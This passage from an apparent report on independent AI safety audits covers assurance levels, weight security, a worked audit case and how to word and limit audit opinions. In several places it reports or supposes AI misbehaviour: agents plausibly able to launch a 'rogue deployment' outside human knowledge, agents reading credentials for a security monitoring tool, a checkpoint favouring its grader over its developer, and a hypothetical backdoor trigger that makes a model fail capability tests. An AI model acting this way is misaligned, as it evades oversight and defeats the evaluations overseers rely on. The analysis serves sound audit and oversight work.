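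Strict rules on conflicts of interest would also shrink the small pool of auditors. Few people understand both AI systems and advanced attacks, and many of them have worked for or advised a frontier developer. Barring them all could leave the work to generalists who would miss the most serious weaknesses. A more workable rule would bar people from auditing controls they helped build, require them to disclose their other ties, and put someone without such ties in charge of the final report.

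## Deciding what a safety audit may conclude

After testing, auditors have to decide how strong a conclusion their evidence supports. An auditor might write "the risk is low" after three weeks with an API or after three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know which kind of audit they are relying on.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

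The levels are adapted from other industries, where auditors give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. AAL-1 corresponds to limited assurance and AAL-2 to reasonable assurance, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 give more assurance than either. A level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
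|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, with an API to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with a partial view inside the models, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
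| AAL-3 | Several years, with all weights and training data and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

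Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, cover only the audit. The security behind a high-level audit could cost far more. Nevo put the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars.

The boundaries between levels are still loosely defined. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says the paper offers only a vision and that real auditing standards need much more detail. Until someone writes those standards, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same work reached AAL-2.

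### Whether the forecasts have held

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become achievable in early to mid-2026, provided companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came close to AAL-2. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they were used. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge.

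The pilot looked beyond public products, as an AAL-2 audit should. But it covered only one kind of risk, and METR reports an assessment window of only four weeks for four companies, while an AAL-2 audit takes months. Nobody seems to have graded the pilot on the AAL scale, but it probably belongs between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

Later work filled some of the gaps. AVERI's test of a Google model showed one way to protect both sides' secrets, though only for a model that fits on one GPU. The six METR staff working inside Anthropic have the kind of access an AAL-2 auditor needs, but their arrangement initially runs for eight weeks, which barely counts as "months". The forecast was roughly right about access but too optimistic about standard methods.

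Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. AAL-3 now looks very unlikely to be ready by early 2027, because it requires continuous automated monitoring and cryptographic records of how the company trained its models. The best public example of such records is OPEN-1B, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

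### The security behind each level

The paper mostly describes trust in terms of the company's honesty. Each level also depends on the company's security, because an honest company may unknowingly give the auditor evidence that an intruder has falsified.

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts written statements about training, and so has to assume that nobody has misled the employees who wrote them. At AAL-2, the auditor reads samples of the logs and checks that the tested model matches the one in use. This protects much better against a careless company, but only weakly against an intruder who altered a few log entries before the audit, because random sampling seldom catches so few changes.

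An AAL-3 auditor watches the company continuously and has to make the demanding assumption that nobody has compromised the monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to show an AAL-3 auditor a clean record for years, and the auditor would then be more confident in a wrong conclusion than a misled AAL-1 auditor would be.

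At AAL-4, testers attack the monitoring itself and take apart hardware samples to look for tampering. The remaining risks include an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic method, which seems more likely now that AI models have begun making discoveries in cryptography.

Brundage and colleagues do not match their AALs one-to-one with RAND's Security Levels, and a simple conversion would be misleading. A Security Level measures how well a company protects its weights, while an AAL measures how well an auditor has checked the company. An auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company has reached only SL2. But if a foreign state could alter the systems that collect the auditor's evidence, no amount of time on site would justify a conclusion that has to hold against that state.

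### Boundary mismatch

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about everything it tested but still misleads readers about the company. One form, boundary mismatch, occurs when an auditor judges a company by its well-defended product and overlooks the poorly defended model weights behind it.

Suppose customers send 100,000 dangerous requests in a year and the product's filters miss 0.5% of them, or 500. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone steals the weights that year and sends 1 million dangerous requests to the stolen copy, which has no filters. The expected number of unfiltered requests from theft is 50,000, a hundred times the number that get past the product's filters. Making those filters perfect would reduce the expected total by about 1%.

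Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to the paper. It recommends auditing the whole company, including training systems and weight storage. If a separate firm assesses security, the lead safety auditor should see that firm's findings and check that the two assessments together leave no gaps. A safety auditor who cannot see the findings should limit any conclusion about misuse to misuse by people who use the public product.

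### A worked case

An auditor examines a model in March and reports three findings.

1. **The model lacks a dangerous skill.** The auditor switched off the filters and spent $100,000 on extra training to bring the skill out. The model still completed only 1 of 50 test tasks.
2. **The public product blocks misuse.** The auditor sent 2,000 dangerous requests from ordinary accounts and got help with 10.
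3. **Training followed policy.** The developer's logs show that every data source went through the required screening.

The auditor concludes that the risk of misuse is low. Now suppose that a thief copies the weights in June.

The first finding mostly still holds, because the auditor tested the model without the filters, which the thief did not take. But a state could spend $10 million on extra training, a hundred times the auditor's budget. The thief can also keep the file for years and combine it with better tools as they appear. The auditor should therefore say only that the model lacked the skill in March, even after $100,000 of extra training.

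The second finding is still true of the product but is irrelevant to the thief. The third still holds because copying a model does not change how the developer trained it. If the policy also promised to protect the weights, the auditor should review that promise, although a company can follow a reasonable policy and still have its weights stolen.

Suppose instead that nobody steals anything, but in September the developer discovers that somebody altered its training logs for February. The auditor can no longer support the third finding, which relied on those logs, though it might be able to keep part of the finding if it received a hash of each day's log at the time.

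Signed checkpoints from the run would help too. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outside assessors examine checkpoints from the middle of training, the data, and the developer's responses to warning signs. Apollo also found that a model's behaviour can change greatly during a run. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo took checkpoints from an OpenAI training run and trained them further on artificial documents. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the system grading it over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Auditors could use such tests to look for unexplained changes around February, though the tests would not show what the missing log entries contained.

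The altered logs also affect the first finding, even though the auditor ran those tests itself. The score of 1 in 50 is still an accurate record of what the model did, but the conclusion that the model lacks the skill assumed that nobody had interfered with training. An intruder might have taught the model to fail such tasks unless a prompt contained a secret trigger. The auditor should keep the score in the report and suspend the conclusion until investigators know what happened in February.

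The second finding is more reliable. The auditor counted the product's answers itself, and did so after February, so the results already reflect any general weakening of the model's refusals. They cannot show what happens when somebody uses a secret trigger. The auditor should state that exception and repeat the test on the current product, which takes little effort.

The overall conclusion of low risk relied on the model lacking the skill and the product blocking misuse. After the theft alone, the conclusion depends only on the model's lack of skill. After the discovery about the logs alone, it depends mainly on the product blocking misuse. If both events happen, a thief can run the model without filters, and the auditor can no longer vouch for the model's abilities. The auditor would then have to withdraw the conclusion, although either event alone would have left part of it supported.

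### Testing whether security is a precondition

Useful audits have already taken place at companies with imperfect security. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. More than a year later, outside assessments still put Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. If auditors had waited for SL4, METR would have done none of its work at the leading companies.

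Some of that work would have been just as sound if the companies had had no security. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, and decided that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and wording, which better protection for the weights would not have fixed.

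A finding that a model is dangerous generally requires less security than a finding that it is safe. If an auditor shows that a safeguard fails, that finding still holds if the model's weights are later stolen. A saboteur could plant false evidence of danger to delay a rival's model, but the developer has a strong incentive to investigate such evidence and can often repeat the test. Nobody at the company has the same incentive to challenge a false result that makes a model look safe.

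Reassuring conclusions are more fragile, because an attacker who can steal the weights or alter the records can invalidate them. These conclusions will probably depend even more on security as models improve, since auditors will have to rely less on what a model cannot do and more on its safeguards.

Strong security would not stop a deceptive company from lying to its auditor. The company could reach SL5 and use the same security measures to keep the auditor away from a hidden model. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. An auditor who suspects something similar needs evidence that the company cannot control, such as independent measurements of computing use. Brundage and colleagues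 say that even AAL-3 would not be enough for a very sceptical reader when the stakes are very high.

Security is a precondition for telling people that a model is safe from a particular attacker, when that attacker could steal the weights or alter the evidence. Auditors can still start an audit, find a flaw or reject a weak argument without it.

### Wording an opinion

Financial auditors have standard forms for cases where they cannot give a clean opinion, and a safety auditor could adapt these to the worked case. Under ISA 705, an international auditing standard, an auditor who finds an important but contained problem gives a qualified opinion, usually with the words "except for". If the auditor cannot get enough evidence and the possible effects are widespread, it issues a disclaimer, giving no opinion. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong in ways that affect them as a whole.

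| Type of opinion | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Unqualified, with a narrow scope | "In March, the public product gave dangerous help in response to 10 of our 2,000 requests." |
| Qualified | "We consider the risk of misuse low, except for misuse by anyone who holds a copy of the weights." |
| Disclaimer | "We give no opinion on whether training followed policy, because somebody altered the February logs and we have no independent copy." |
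| Adverse | "The developer claims that two people approve every access to the weights. We found that this is false." |

The auditor should put the exception in the same sentence as the conclusion, because a reader who sees "low risk" on the first page may never reach a limitation on page 40. Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, though auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same misunderstanding in AI.

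When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning that they should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but that standard generally treats missing evidence as grounds for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, without presuming what the evidence would have shown. Their stricter rule would discourage companies from hiding bad results. It could also punish a company for protecting a real secret, so somebody independent should first decide whether the refusal was justified.

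An auditor also has to list anything the two sides agreed to leave out. For example, MINT Research reports that the agreed scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face incident excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. If the auditor didn't list that exclusion, a reader might assume that an account of what the agents did also explains why they did it.

### Expiry dates and conditions

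An opinion needs an end date because models and their safeguards keep changing. The methods are struggling to keep up as well. AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Auditors already limit some of their opinions to particular models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, it promised an updated review if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. The March review also refers to security and monitoring safeguards as a condition, so readers who later learn that one of them failed have reason to revisit its conclusion.

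Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification should list its conditions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. For the worked case, the auditor might write:

> This opinion applies to the model and product settings whose hashes appear in the appendix. It expires on 30 September, or sooner if the developer trains the model further, weakens a filter, or has good reason to suspect that somebody has copied the weights or altered the training records. It does not cover attackers stronger than those in the attached security audit.

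The hard part is deciding which changes should cancel the opinion. If every small update did, the opinion might lapse several times a week, and customers would start to ignore it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. A developer and auditor could agree on a threshold in advance. For example, the opinion might lapse if the share of dangerous requests that succeed in regular automated tests rises from 0.5% to more than 1%.

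Some audit findings also go out of date faster than others. The paper suggests examining governance and general security once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and incidents as they happen, and monitoring a product's behaviour continuously. An Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 requires audits only once a year. According to MINT Research, it applies from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must commission compliance audits and publish summaries. A yearly audit is reasonable for checking whether a company follows its policies, but its findings about a particular product could be out of date within weeks.

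Expiry conditions are also weak against theft, because an opinion that lapses when the developer suspects a theft will remain in force if nobody notices one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of theft each year and the developer notices half of all thefts. The chance that the weights have been stolen without anyone noticing is 2.5% after one year and about 7% after three. Renewing the opinion does not reset this risk unless the auditor also looks for signs of a past theft. The sample opinion therefore names the attackers it covers as well as giving an expiry date.

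### When to decline

Sometimes an auditor should decline to give even a qualified opinion. If a government asks whether a model's safeguards would protect it from a hostile state, and the developer's security is around SL3, the auditor cannot give that assurance. An opinion that excluded theft by the state would leave out what the government wanted to know. The auditor should also decline if the company controls all the evidence and the reader needs protection against deception by that company.

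A refusal is more useful if the auditor explains what evidence would change its mind. It could write: "We cannot conclude that the safeguards would hold against a state. We would reconsider after an independent test of weight security against such an attacker and a review of training records that the developer could not have altered." The developer then knows what to fix, and the government knows not to rely on the safeguards in the meantime.
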